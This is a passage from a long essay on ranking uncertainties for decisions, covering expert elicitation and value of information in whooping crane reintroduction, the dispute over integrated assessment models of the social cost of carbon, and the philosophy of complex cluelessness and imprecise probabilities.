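*Expert elicitation* is a structured way of getting numbers from people who know a subject when there are too few data. The panel listed 34 possible causes of the failure. Each member spread 34 points among them, and the eight causes with the most points stayed in the analysis. Each member then spread 40 points over those eight, heard the others' evidence, and could revise the allocation. The average share of points given to each cause became the probability of that hypothesis.

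The group also drew up seven strategies by asking what would help most if each hypothesis were true. Ten experts then predicted how every strategy would turn out under every hypothesis on four measures, making 224 predictions each. They first answered alone, so that no confident speaker could sway the others, then compared and revised their answers, and finally answered again by email.

The panel gave 59.9% of the weight to the fledging rate (the number of young per pair that survive to migrate), 16.3% to adult survival, 13.4% to the number of pairs and 10.4% to the birds' physical condition. Runge and colleagues combined the four measures into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the best predicted result on all of them.

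These inputs were guesses, but they were better grounded than the chatbot's figures for soil animals because several of the experts had worked with this flock for years. That experience matters because, as *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* points out, on some topics no expert knows enough to support a prediction. However, the panel gave only single best guesses, without ranges or any statement of confidence.

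### The table of hypotheses and strategies

With no further information, the best strategy was to restore the refuge's meadows to produce more food. Its expected score was 0.590, against 0.475 for the runner-up and 0.106 for carrying on as before. The next table shows which strategy the panel thought best under each hypothesis. "Rescuing" eggs means taking them from nests that look abandoned, and "swapping" means replacing eggs with captive-laid ones that are closer to hatching.

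| Hypothesis | Probability | Best strategy if true | Score of that strategy | Score of restoring meadows | Value of resolving the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies drive birds off their nests | 29.1% | Stop rescuing eggs | 0.589 | 0.373 | 0.063 |
| Too little food on the refuge | 22.8% | Restore meadows | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0 |
| Hand-rearing left the birds poor parents | 11.9% | Keep people away | 0.485 | 0.429 | 0.007 |
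| People disturb the nests | 10.0% | Swap eggs | 0.740 | 0.363 | 0.038 |
| The birds are too young | 9.4% | Restore meadows | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0 |
| Too little food on the refuge and in winter | 6.6% | Restore meadows | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0 |
| Too little food in winter or on migration | 5.9% | Restore meadows | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0 |
| Biologists take eggs from nests that are still in use | 4.4% | Swap eggs | 0.662 | 0.436 | 0.010 |

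The last column follows from the others by the formula for the value of resolving one input. Take the black flies. If a test confirmed that they were the cause, the manager would stop rescuing eggs instead of restoring meadows, and the score would rise from 0.373 to 0.589. If the test ruled them out, restoring meadows would still be best, so nothing would change. The test is therefore worth

$$0.291 \times (0.589 - 0.373) \approx 0.063$$

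Resolving all eight hypotheses would raise the expected score from 0.590 to 0.707, so the value of perfect information is 0.117. Black flies account for 54% of that and human disturbance for 32%. Almost all of the gain would come from the fledging rate, which would rise from 0.185 to 0.232 young per pair.

Some of the interventions could also do harm. If the birds were merely too young, four of the six would score worse than waiting.

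### A likely hypothesis and one worth testing

The most probable hypothesis was also the most valuable to test, but the others ranked differently by probability than by value. Food shortage on the refuge had a probability of 22.8%, but testing it was worth nothing because the manager would restore the meadows whatever the test found. The hypothesis that biologists were taking eggs too soon had a probability of only 4.4%, but testing it was worth more than testing any of five more probable hypotheses.

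Runge and colleagues calculated how much the manager would learn by trying each strategy and watching the result. Restoring meadows, the best strategy, would reveal little about the cause of the failure. The most informative strategy would be killing the flies with insecticide if the manager could measure the results very precisely, and stopping the egg rescues otherwise.

The calculation leaves out the loss from learning this way. If the scores are read as yearly results, stopping the egg rescues for a year scores about 0.26 lower than restoring meadows, while complete information adds only 0.117 in each later year. The experiment would need more than two years of better management to make up the loss.

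### What other weights would have done

The choice of meadows was robust. Every panel member's weighting of the four measures favored meadows, and on the published scores meadows stay narrowly ahead even without all three food hypotheses, because the panel expected meadows to attract more pairs no matter what caused the nest failures. The ranking of what to learn was less robust. The next table repeats the calculation with two changes, made one at a time.

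| Hypothesis | Panel's probabilities | Equal probabilities | Panel's probabilities, without the option to stop rescuing eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| Human disturbance | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.038 |
| Eggs taken too soon | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Hand-rearing | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

If all eight hypotheses are equally likely, human disturbance ranks first and black flies third. A smaller change to the panel's probabilities is enough to reverse its top two. Each percentage point counts about 1.7 times as much for disturbance as for flies, so a panel that gave flies 20% and disturbance 13% would have ranked disturbance first.

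The last column matters more because it concerns a number that Runge and colleagues themselves doubted. If flies were driving the birds off their nests, one would expect killing flies to be the best response, but the panel's averages favoured leaving the eggs alone. The researchers thought this might be deliberate, but it could also have come from unclear wording, tired experts or the averaging.

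The two strategies have almost the same predicted fledging rate under the fly hypothesis, 0.204 and 0.199. About 60% of the gap in their scores comes from adult survival, which the panel predicted would be 93.6% if biologists stopped rescuing eggs and 92.5% if they killed the flies. This difference of about one percentage point between averaged guesses has a large effect because the panel's survival predictions all lay between 92.1% and 93.9%, and the scoring stretched that range to cover the whole 16.3% weight. The difference did much to put flies first. Disturbance would have come first if stopping the egg rescues had scored below about 0.50 instead of 0.589.

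For the fledging rate alone, flies rank first with the doubtful option (0.023) or without it (0.022), compared with 0.013 for disturbance. A manager who cared mainly about young birds could have trusted the ranking more than the combined score suggests. Runge and colleagues did not check how much the results varied between experts, although they believed this mattered less than the choice among hypotheses.

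### The test on the rivers

In the springs of 2011 and 2012, biologists treated two rivers near the refuge with a bacterium that kills black fly larvae, according to the International Crane Foundation, a conservation charity that helps run the reintroduction. Barzen, Converse and colleagues (2018), in *Examination of multiple working hypotheses to address reproductive failure*, found that the chance of a nest hatching doubled when the flies were suppressed. Nests were also less likely to survive when flies were more abundant, particularly one species that feeds on birds. Nesting experience made no difference, and the number of generations a bird's ancestors had spent in captivity made only a small difference.

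The top-ranked hypothesis turned out to be largely right about the nests. This supports the method less than it seems to, because experts also favoured that hypothesis. A manager who simply tested the most likely explanation would have run the same experiment. Biologists had seen flies swarming around the nests in 2007 and 2008, and Clemson University's *Whooping Cranes* describes the research on flies that followed. A better test of the calculation would be a case where its ranking differed from the order of the probabilities, such as human disturbance against food shortage, but Barzen and colleagues tested neither hypothesis.

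The table also did not include what managers did in response to the result. The panel's predictions implied that if flies were to blame, managers should stop taking eggs from nests. Instead, biologists began deliberately taking eggs from first nests that were at risk, so that the pairs would lay again after the flies had gone. From 2011, according to *Natal dispersal of Whooping Cranes in the reintroduced Eastern Migratory Population*, they also raised some young birds in eastern Wisconsin, where there are fewer flies. The figure of 0.063 therefore measured the benefit of a change that managers did not make, and the real benefit came from options that the panel had not considered.

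### The chicks that hatched

Barzen and colleagues reported that better hatching did not lead to better reproductive success. The yearly counts in *EMP Field Team Annual Report 2025* (Gordon, Laack and colleagues, 2026) show how the problem moved from hatching to a later stage.

| Years | Nests | Chicks hatched | Chicks that learned to fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | 58 | 11 | 3 |
| 2011–2013 | 74 | 16 | 3 |
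| 2014–2025 | 345 | 181 | 33 |

Chicks hatched per nest nearly tripled between the first period and the last, but fewer than one in five of the later chicks survived to fly. The improvement in hatching may not all be due to the new management, since the birds were also older by then.

From 2014 to 2025, about one chick fledged for every eight nesting pairs, a rate of 0.125. The experts had predicted 0.07 if flies were the cause and managers carried on as before, and 0.20 if managers killed the flies. The actual rate was closer to the lower prediction, but the comparison is loose because the managers did something else and the counts cover the whole flock.

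The 2009 panel predicted the fledging rate as a single quantity, and all eight of its hypotheses were about why nests failed. Understandably, none was about what kills chicks after they hatch, since only two chicks had hatched before the panel met that March. The ranking therefore could not include the question that now matters most. Runge and colleagues had warned that the true cause might not be among their eight hypotheses, in which case the value of information could be higher than they calculated.

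The biologists later repeated their ranking. *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (2020) reports that by 2015 they were still substantially uncertain about the causes of the failure, and describes a new round of expert judgement that treated nesting and fledging separately. Converse, Strobel and Barzen also calculated the value of information separately for nest success and chick survival in *Reproductive failure in the Eastern Migratory Population* (2019). They thought flies were unlikely to be the only cause of nest failure, and they understood chick deaths less well.

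Some answers have since come from ordinary field records. In *Whooping Crane Chick Survival in the Reintroduced Eastern Migratory Population*, Thompson, Caven and colleagues (2025) followed 194 chicks that hatched between 2006 and 2023, of which 36 fledged. Chicks did better with experienced parents and without a sibling. Managers can take one egg from a nest of two and raise the chick in captivity, as they did at several nests in 2025. Providing experienced parents is harder because the flock loses too many experienced adults.

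### The flock since 2009

The flock had about 86 birds in October 2009. On 1 July 2026 it had 64, according to the International Crane Foundation's *Whooping Crane Eastern Population Update* (2026), and only 15 of those had hatched in the wild. The recovery plan calls for a self-sustaining flock of at least 100 birds and 25 breeding pairs.

This flock cannot do so yet. Biologists have released 324 captive-raised birds since 2001, but numbers have still fallen. About 88% of adults survive each year, so a flock of this size loses roughly eight birds annually, while wild nests have added fewer than three fledglings a year since 2014. Flies are still part of the problem. In 2026 they drove three pairs off their nests in Juneau County, where the refuge lies. By 1 July, eleven chicks had hatched across Wisconsin and five of them had gone missing.

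## Climate economics and the charge of uselessness

Biologists had tested the crane panel's top hypothesis on two rivers within three years. Economists who estimate the harm from climate change have no such test, because most of the harm lies decades or centuries ahead. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argues that their models are close to useless for choosing policy, and that assigning probabilities to the inputs does not help. If he is right about the probabilities, economists cannot use the models to rank the uncertainties either.

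### From a ton of carbon dioxide to a cost today

An *integrated assessment model* joins a simplified model of the climate to a model of the world economy. Economists use it to estimate the *social cost of carbon*, the harm in today's money from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The calculation has four stages:

1. Emissions. Population, economic growth and emissions per dollar of output determine how much the world emits each year.
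2. Warming. The emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which raises the temperature.
3. Damage. An equation called the *damage function* converts the temperature into lost income.
4. Cost today. A discount rate converts the future losses into today's money.

The analyst runs the model with and without a small extra emission and adds up the discounted differences in consumption. Weyant (2014) reports in *Integrated assessment of climate change* that nearly all estimates come from three models: DICE, by William Nordhaus of Yale; PAGE, by Chris Hope of Cambridge; and FUND, by Richard Tol.

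Nordhaus's work in 2008 implied a cost of about $20 a ton or less, while Nicholas Stern's 2007 review, which used PAGE, implied more than $200. Both agree that extra emissions do harm, whereas for soil animals even the sign of the effect was in dispute. The question is whether models that disagree this much about the size of a harm can still show which inputs matter most.

### Pindyck's case

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, traces the gap between Nordhaus and Stern mainly to their inputs, starting with the discount rate. In the simplest version of the theory, the rate is

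$$R = \delta + \eta g$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, $\delta$ is how much less we value welfare because it comes later, and $\eta$ is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Stern set $\delta$ near 0 and $\eta$ at 1 on ethical grounds. Nordhaus set them at 1.5% and 2 to match market data. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rates are 2% and 5.5%. A loss of $1,000 a century from now then counts as about $138 today on Stern's inputs and less than $5 on Nordhaus's. Pindyck sees no way for economics to settle the choice, since it depends on how much we care about later generations.

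The next input is climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If $\lambda_0$ is the warming without feedbacks and $f$ is the combined strength of the feedbacks, then

$$\lambda = \frac{\lambda_0}{1-f}$$

Without feedbacks the warming is about 1.2°C. It rises to 2.4°C if $f$ is 0.5, 3°C at 0.6, 4°C at 0.7 and 6°C at 0.8. Equal steps in $f$ produce larger and larger steps in warming, so modest uncertainty about the feedbacks leaves some chance of extreme warming. Pindyck thought that the strength of the main feedbacks, and even their sign, might stay unknown for the foreseeable future. Research on clouds has since shown that he was too pessimistic about the sign.

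His harshest criticism is of the damage function. DICE uses

$$L(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \pi_1 T + \pi_2 T^2}$$

where $T$ is the warming and $L$ is the share of income that remains. Pindyck says that neither theory nor data supports this equation, and that modellers choose its parameters to match common opinion about small amounts of warming. Nordhaus, for example, pointed to an IPCC statement that 4°C could cost 1–5% of world income, but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of models like his.

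The table shows how little this matching constrains the curve. Its curves omit the linear term, replace the square with other powers, and all give a loss of 2% at 3°C. Pindyck compares the square with the cube. The sixth power is an extreme case added here for illustration.

| Warming | Income lost, square | Income lost, cube | Income lost, sixth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
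| 3°C | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5°C | 5% | 9% | 30% |
| 7°C | 10% | 21% | 77% |

The three curves nearly agree up to 3°C of warming and differ widely above that. Economists have good data on how hot years affect harvests and deaths, but none on how a 5°C rise affects a modern economy.

Warming may also slow economic growth, but the DICE damage function only lowers the level of income in each year. Pindyck cites a study of 136 countries over 50 years that found an effect on growth but none on the level of income. Slowing growth from 2% to 1.9% a year leaves people about 9% poorer after a century than they would have been.

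Pindyck's last complaint is that the models leave out catastrophe, which he considers the main reason for strict limits on emissions. At ordinary discount rates, the most likely amounts of warming do too little damage to justify such limits.

### Do probabilities help?

Pindyck (2015) rejects the possible reply that modellers should give each uncertain input a probability distribution, so that thousands of random runs can show the range of results. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, a working paper for an article that appeared in 2017, he says we can learn "nothing" from putting arbitrary distributions on the parameters of an arbitrary function.

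He had tried it himself with three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance. They led to very different estimates of how much people should pay to avoid the warming, because they differed in the chance of extreme outcomes. This is a stronger result than Grilo's comparison of two distributions for nematodes, because here even the variance was the same.

Pindyck also thinks the models mislead people. A computer model with many equations looks scientific, and officials may trust it more than they would trust the opinions that went into it. He compares the models to *The Limits to Growth*, which used simulations in the 1970s to argue that the world would soon run out of resources. He thinks its argument ignored basic economics and that people believed it because it came from a computer.

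Pindyck's alternative is to ask experts directly about catastrophes. In his example, climate change might cut world income in 50 years by 10%, 30% or 50%, with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%. The analyst calculates the present value of avoiding those losses and divides it by the tons of emissions the world would have to cut. This is easier to check than DICE, but the result still depends on the discount rate. The expected loss is 7.5% of income, which is equivalent to 4.6% today at a discount rate of 1% and 0.7% at 5%, a sevenfold difference. Pindyck accepts this and suggests using a range of rates.

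### Replies from the modellers

Weyant, an engineer at Stanford, agrees that Pindyck's points about the inputs deserve careful study but thinks Pindyck misunderstands what the models are for. People cannot solve a system of interacting equations in their heads, but a model lets them work out what follows from each set of assumptions. Weyant says the models' most important contribution may be to highlight critical issues such as discounting, risk and damages. He considers the estimates a good starting point for climate policy but a poor basis for final decisions.

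An old defence of economic models is that they provide insights rather than numbers. John Weyant's author page at C2ES, a climate policy organisation, lists a paper of his titled *Economic Models Provide Insights Not Numbers*. In *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017), Weyant adds that much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in the science, which would affect any other method too.

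Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, also defend the numbers, because governments need them. In 2006 the US road safety agency put no value on cutting carbon dioxide when it set fuel economy rules, on the grounds that the estimates varied too widely. In practice this meant using a value of zero, and a court overruled the agency, finding that the value was uncertain but "certainly not zero".

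They also doubt that a panel of experts would do better. Many of the people who know the subject best have spent their careers building these models, so a panel that could not use the models would have to exclude those people or ask them to forget what they know. Pindyck partly answers this objection in his 2015 paper by letting experts draw on the models if they wish.

Among other things, they want any method to show which research would improve the estimate most, and they credit the US government's calculations with doing so. A group of agencies ran the models DICE, PAGE and FUND on five economic scenarios, with 10,000 random values of climate sensitivity for each, making 150,000 runs at every discount rate. The results showed researchers how much the estimate depends on the discount rate, climate sensitivity and the damage function. The attention this drew helped prompt new work on damages.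 For example, one team combined insurers' property values, elevation maps and hurricane tracks to estimate losses on the US East Coast.

### Pindyck's own ranking

Pindyck concedes that models help economists to organise their thinking and see what role each parameter plays, and he praises Nordhaus's early work for doing so. He also ranks uncertainties himself, arguing from a comparison of the models' estimates that the discount rate matters far more than the choice of model. So the two sides agree that one can learn something about a model's inputs even when nobody should trust its final numbers.

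But they disagree about the order. The first three rows of the table use the US government's figures for 2020 emissions, and the last uses Weyant's comparison of the models.

| Change | Social cost of carbon | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate from 5% to 2.5% | $12 to $62 | 5 |
| Average run to 95th percentile, at 3% | $42 to $123 | 3 |
| 2010 versions of the models to 2016 versions, at 3% | $26 to $42 | 1.6 |
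| FUND to PAGE, with similar inputs | not given | about 16 |

On these figures, the choice of model matters more than the discount rate. Pindyck's claim is right if the rate can run from 1% to 5%, the values he mentions, because that range changes the present value of a loss a century from now by a factor of almost 50. Which matters more therefore depends on how wide a range of discount rates the analyst considers reasonable.

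A made-up example shows what kinds of changes can leave a ranking intact. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 3°C of warming and a 10% chance of 7°C, and damage rises with either the square or the sixth power of warming. The table varies the probability of the sixth-power curve. The last two columns give the total Sobol' index of each input, which is the share of variance that would remain if one knew only the other input.

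| Probability of the sixth power | Expected loss of income | Warming | Damage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 96% | 39% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 93% | 67% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 96% | 42% |

The expected loss more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, but warming ranks first in every row. Someone with no idea how likely the steeper damage curve is could still say that warming matters most and that the damage curve is important too. So "nothing" is too strong an answer to Pindyck's question.

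But the first row supports him. An analyst who considers only the square will find that the damage curve explains none of the variance, while one who gives the alternative a 1% chance will find that it is involved in 39%. Varying the parameters of a single equation cannot reveal that the equation is wrong. Changing one input at a time would also miss the problem, because with warming held at its most likely value, 3°C, all the curves give the same loss.

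### DICE under two kinds of sensitivity analysis

Nordhaus ran this kind of one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis on the 2007 version of DICE. He took eight inputs that earlier studies had marked as important and moved each by one to six standard deviations from its mean. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014) reprinted his results in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, then analysed the same eight inputs by varying them all together. The table gives some of Nordhaus's figures for the social cost of carbon, in dollars per ton of carbon. The starting value is $28.10, or about $7.70 per ton of carbon dioxide.

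| Input changed | 1 standard deviation | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage function | 41.0 | 53.9 | 66.8 | 105.6 |
| Climate sensitivity | 38.1 | 46.4 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Productivity growth | 36.1 | 48.1 | 51.2 | 62.8 |
| Long-run population | 32.1 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 48.8 |
| Cost of a clean replacement for fossil fuels | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

Climate sensitivity ranks second at one standard deviation, third at two and second from three onwards. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this method cannot identify the key inputs, because the analyst has no basis for choosing which column to use. This is a fault, but a small one here, because the same three inputs rank in the top three in every column.

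The results for world emissions in 2105 are less stable. Productivity growth has by far the largest effect up to five standard deviations, raising emissions from 19 billion tons of carbon a year to as much as 104 billion. At six standard deviations, emissions fall to 25 billion and productivity growth ranks third. One possible reason is that DICE limits total fossil fuel extraction, so such a rich world would use up its supply early.

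For their own ranking, Anderson and colleagues first let all eight inputs vary at random. For each input, they then measured how much the whole distribution of results changes, on average, once that input is known. If the two distributions are $f_Y$ and $f_{Y|X_i}$, the measure is

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\int \big|f_Y(y) - f_{Y|X_i}(y)\big|\,dy\right]$$

The measure is 0 if the input gives no information about the result, and it never exceeds 1. Unlike a share of variance, it works well with skewed distributions and correlated inputs. It doesn't change if the analyst switches to a logarithmic scale.

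For the social cost of carbon, this method ranked the same three inputs highest as Nordhaus's method had. For emissions, productivity growth still ranked first, but several inputs that had looked negligible on their own turned out to matter.

The larger difference is in the interactions. Interactions between pairs of inputs produced about 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61% of the variance in emissions. The strongest interaction for the social cost of carbon was between productivity growth and the cost of the clean replacement for fossil fuels, the input in the last row of the table. Changing that cost alone had no visible effect, even at six standard deviations, so a researcher reading Nordhaus's figures would have dropped it. This is a real case of the A × B example, in which two inputs matter only in combination.

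Computing time is no longer much of a reason to avoid such an analysis. With 10,000 random runs and all 51 of DICE's inputs, the most direct method would take about 26 million runs, but Anderson and colleagues instead reuse the original 10,000.

### How analysts choose the inputs

Nordhaus's eight inputs did not include the discount rate. He held fixed the two DICE inputs for it, which correspond to $\delta$ and $\eta$, so the ranking left out the input that Pindyck thinks nearly determines the answer. An earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty in climate change modelling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2012), warned against using intuition to decide which inputs are important before doing the analysis meant to identify them.

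Some selection is hard to avoid. The comparison of methods by Newman and colleagues included a crop model with around 200 inputs, but the final analyses covered only 6 to 13 inputs per model, which specialists chose after seeing the first results. If the specialists wrongly leave out an input, agreement among the methods will not reveal the mistake. Newman and colleagues also advise that a model with several kinds of result will often need a separate ranking for each. In DICE, productivity growth ranks first for emissions but not for the social cost of carbon.

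Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why so many analysts still change one input at a time. Changing many inputs at once is more likely to crash the model. Modellers trust their central estimates and don't like to stray far from them. When only one input changes, it is obvious what caused the change in the result. Many economists also use "sensitivity analysis" to mean a check on whether a conclusion holds up.

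Another, less innocent reason is that an honest analysis may show that a project could bring large losses as well as large gains, which is not what a client wants to hear. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer, who thought this could tempt modellers to adjust the input ranges until the results look acceptable. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a guide to software for these calculations, report that people are put off by what has been called "destructive honesty", meaning that a full analysis may reveal so much uncertainty that the model is no longer much use for policy.

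Pindyck thinks random simulations help modellers hide how little they know, but a simulation with ranges as wide as their actual uncertainty would expose it. For DICE, such a simulation would have to vary the discount rate and try several shapes of damage function, and it would probably give a social cost of carbon anywhere from a few dollars to several hundred. An official could not use that result to set a tax, but could see which inputs produced the spread.

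Neither side in the dispute between Nordhaus and Stern had such an analysis. Both sides and their allies published sensitivity tests, but all of these changed one input at a time. Anderson and colleagues cite a review by Saltelli and d'Hombres, who concluded that the tests therefore did not help either side support its case.

### When to trust the ranking

The middle position, that a model can show what matters without giving a reliable number, holds under three conditions:

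1. The range of each input has support from outside the model, such as measurements, physical limits or the results of independent groups, and the ranking holds across the other ranges that informed people would accept.
2. All the inputs vary together.
3. The model leaves out nothing that could outweigh what it includes.

Climate sensitivity comes closest to meeting the first condition, because physics and observations limit its plausible values. The damage function meets it only for warming up to about 3°C. The exponent Grilo used to compare species does not meet it.

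The third condition is the hardest to check, because no calculation inside a model can show what the model leaves out. Running several models helps a little. The US agencies did this, and Gillingham does it in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* for forecasts without new climate policy. But DICE, PAGE and FUND share a weakness, because modellers base the damages in all three on opinion about small amounts of warming.

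Economists are still working on these problems. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, calls the models pivotal tools and reviews newer ways of handling uncertainty in them. Better calculation methods can meet the second condition, but the first and third depend on evidence and on what the modeller thought to include.

DICE met only the second condition, and only after Anderson and colleagues redid the analysis. The exact ranking of the inputs does not look reliable, but the broad finding that damages and climate sensitivity strongly affect the social cost of carbon still does, because it held at every step size and with both methods.

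Metcalf and Stock find it hard to imagine economists agreeing on the discount rate any time soon, since part of the disagreement is about ethics. A funder who accepts that would fund research on damages, even if the discount rate ranked first. In the earlier table of damage curves, the square and the cube differ by 0.3% of income at 2°C, so a study would have to estimate today's damages very precisely to tell them apart. It may be easier to get evidence on whether warming slows growth, an effect that DICE's equation leaves out.

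## Whether research is worth doing if we are clueless

Economists who disagree about almost everything in the climate models still agree that better evidence on damages would help. Grilo, GiveWell and the crane biologists also thought better evidence would help with their own questions. But funding research is itself an action, and most of its effects over the coming centuries are as hard to foresee as those of a bednet or a plate of beef. Someone who cannot tell whether any action does good on balance may therefore be unable to tell whether research does.

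### Complex cluelessness

In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves set out the general problem, which is that an action's foreseeable effects are probably small compared with all the effects it will ever have. Gregory Lewis's *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* illustrates this with a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, and Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Bednets clearly do more good in the next few years. But saving children may raise or lower the future population, a larger population may help or hinder economic growth and political stability, and each of those may make the distant future better or worse. These effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly, and their net effect probably outweighs the benefit we can measure.

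Donating a minute later might change next year's weather or which children people conceive, but we have no more reason to expect a good result than a bad one, so we can ignore such effects. This is *simple cluelessness*. In *complex cluelessness*, we have reasons to expect good effects and reasons to expect bad ones, but no clear method for weighing them.

Greaves explored the idea that people in this position should have imprecise credences, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen later argued for it more firmly. He thinks a single precise distribution would "radically understate the depth of our uncertainty". Each probability in the set then gives every option its own expected value, so choosing requires a new rule. The *maximality rule* excludes an option $a$ only if some other option $b$ is better on every probability $P$ in the set $\mathcal{P}$:

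$$\mathbb{E}_P[u(b)] > \mathbb{E}_P[u(a)] \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}$$

Every option that passes this test is permissible. For the invented charity, with the odds of a good side effect between 40% and 60%, acting has an expected value between −100 and +102. The rule therefore permits both acting and not acting, as it would for soil animals on St. Jules's range. If the options were exactly equal, a bonus of one unit for acting would settle the choice, but here it only moves the range to between −99 and +103, so both options remain permissible.

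Research avoids the problem in this example. If the charity could learn the sign for free and then choose, its expected value would be between 202 and 304, which is better than either acting or not acting at every probability in the range. So having only a range of probabilities does not by itself make research not worth doing. The problem arises when a study answers only part of the question or has side effects of its own.

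### Lewis's reply

Lewis agrees that the uncertainty is deep, but he rejects the ranges and thinks we can always give a best guess. In cases of complex cluelessness that guess is *fragile*, meaning that more thought would probably change it, whereas a *resilient* guess would stay the same. Suppose he thinks for a few minutes about the long-run effects of bednets and concludes that they probably balance out. He should act on that answer if he only had those few minutes, or if he had reached it after a thousand years of thought. Otherwise he should keep thinking, because so much depends on a guess that could easily change.

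Lewis would rank uncertainties and divide research time among them according to how much each affects the total and how much an hour of work improves the guess. An hour of work does nothing to improve a guess about how a donation's timing affects hurricanes. Whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the distant future is much harder to study than how many deaths a bednet prevents, but he considers it the better use of time because it matters so much more.

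He admits that even a decade of thought about growth might move his central estimate while reducing his remaining uncertainty only a little. The value of such thought depends on how close the options are. For someone who updates in the standard way, the variance of the change in the central estimate equals the expected reduction in variance. If a bell-shaped estimate is centred exactly on zero, removing 1% of its variance yields 10% of the value of perfect information. With Grilo's best guess for nematodes, which is some way below zero, removing 1% of the variance yielded less than 0.2% of that value. Lewis's argument for studying hard questions is therefore strongest when the best guess is that the options are almost exactly tied.

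Lewis's evidence for precise guesses comes from forecasting. In December 2017, a forecasting site asked whether any other EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis gave it 10% without looking anything up, and no country did. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5, he scored about 0.23 over all his forecasts, while the median forecaster scored about 0.32 on the same questions. Someone with a wide range of probabilities for the referendum could not have said whether to accept a bet at even odds, and would have missed a likely profit.

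Forecasters have past cases to draw on, and they find out whether they were right. Lewis replies that they still have to extrapolate, as when they judge how much a rumour should raise the chance that an official loses his job, so the difference is one of degree. That is fair, but the degree matters a lot because nobody has ever scored a guess about the distant future. Lewis also quotes the economist Phil Trammell, who suggests that on some questions our guesses are no better than random for a period that could last thousandths of a second or thousands of years. If so, a study that ends within that period is worth nothing, and we cannot learn from forecasting records how long it lasts for questions that never resolve.

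### When learning widens the range

Good's theorem assumes precise probabilities, and it fails for people whose probabilities are ranges. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss decides which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet on black wins 3 units or loses 1. However the marbles are divided, the probability of black is 50%, so the bet has an expected value of 1 unit, and refusing it is worth 0.

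Now suppose the bettor can find out, for free, which urn the coin picked. That urn may contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so her probability of black widens from exactly 50% to the whole range from 0% to 100%, and the bet is worth anything between −1 and 3. This happens whichever urn the coin picked, and is called *dilation*.

What she does next depends on her decision rule. A cautious rule called *gamma-maximin* picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Once she knows the urn, the bet's lowest expected value is −1, so she refuses it and gets 0. If she foresees this, she will pay up to 1 unit to avoid finding out.

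The problem would disappear if she knew what was in the urns. Suppose one contains eight black marbles and two white, and the other the reverse. If she learned it was the first, she would bet and expect to get 2.2. If she learned it was the second, she would refuse. On average she would get 1.1, slightly more than the 1 she gets without learning which urn it is.

A charity could face the same problem with the two questions about farmland and nematodes. Suppose a programme is certain to do one unit of good, and is equally likely to raise or lower the nematode population. The charity has only a range for how good nematodes' lives are, so the expected effect of a larger population is anywhere from −20 to +20. A smaller population has the opposite effect.

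| What the charity knows | Expected value of the programme | Choice under gamma-maximin | Lowest expected value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | exactly 1 | Run it | 1 |
| The programme raises the population | −19 to 21 | Stop it | 0 |
| The programme lowers the population | −19 to 21 | Stop it | 0 |

Before the study, the effects of a rise and a fall in population cancel out under every probability in the charity's set. Afterwards, the charity stops the programme whatever the study found, and loses the one unit of benefit it was sure of. A charity with a precise belief would avoid this loss. If it put the effect of a larger population at +5, it would run the programme only if the study found that the population rises, for an average of 3 units instead of 1.

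Ignoring information can also lead to better predictions. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes someone who knows the probability of an event but not how the event relates to a second fact, which she then observes. If the event is 90% likely, she can predict it and be right nine times in ten. Once she observes the second fact, the event could have any probability from 0 to 1, so under the cautious rule she guesses at random and is right half the time.

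This kind of caution is common. Pettigrew discusses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win a prize if the ball is red than if it is black, but would rather win if it is "black or yellow" than if it is "red or yellow". If they learned that the ball was not yellow, both choices would become a choice between red and black, and they would have to answer both the same way. One of those answers would go against their original preference, so in that case they would pay not to find out whether the ball was yellow.

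Evidence can also fail to change a range. Lewis gives the example of a coin whose bias could be anything. However many times it comes up heads, the range of possible answers stays the same, because after any sequence of tosses, each answer still follows from some starting belief in the set. He expects the same with bednets. Even if several studies found that saving lives increases the population, a few beliefs in the set that barely respond to evidence could still imply the opposite, and that is enough for the maximality rule to give no verdict.

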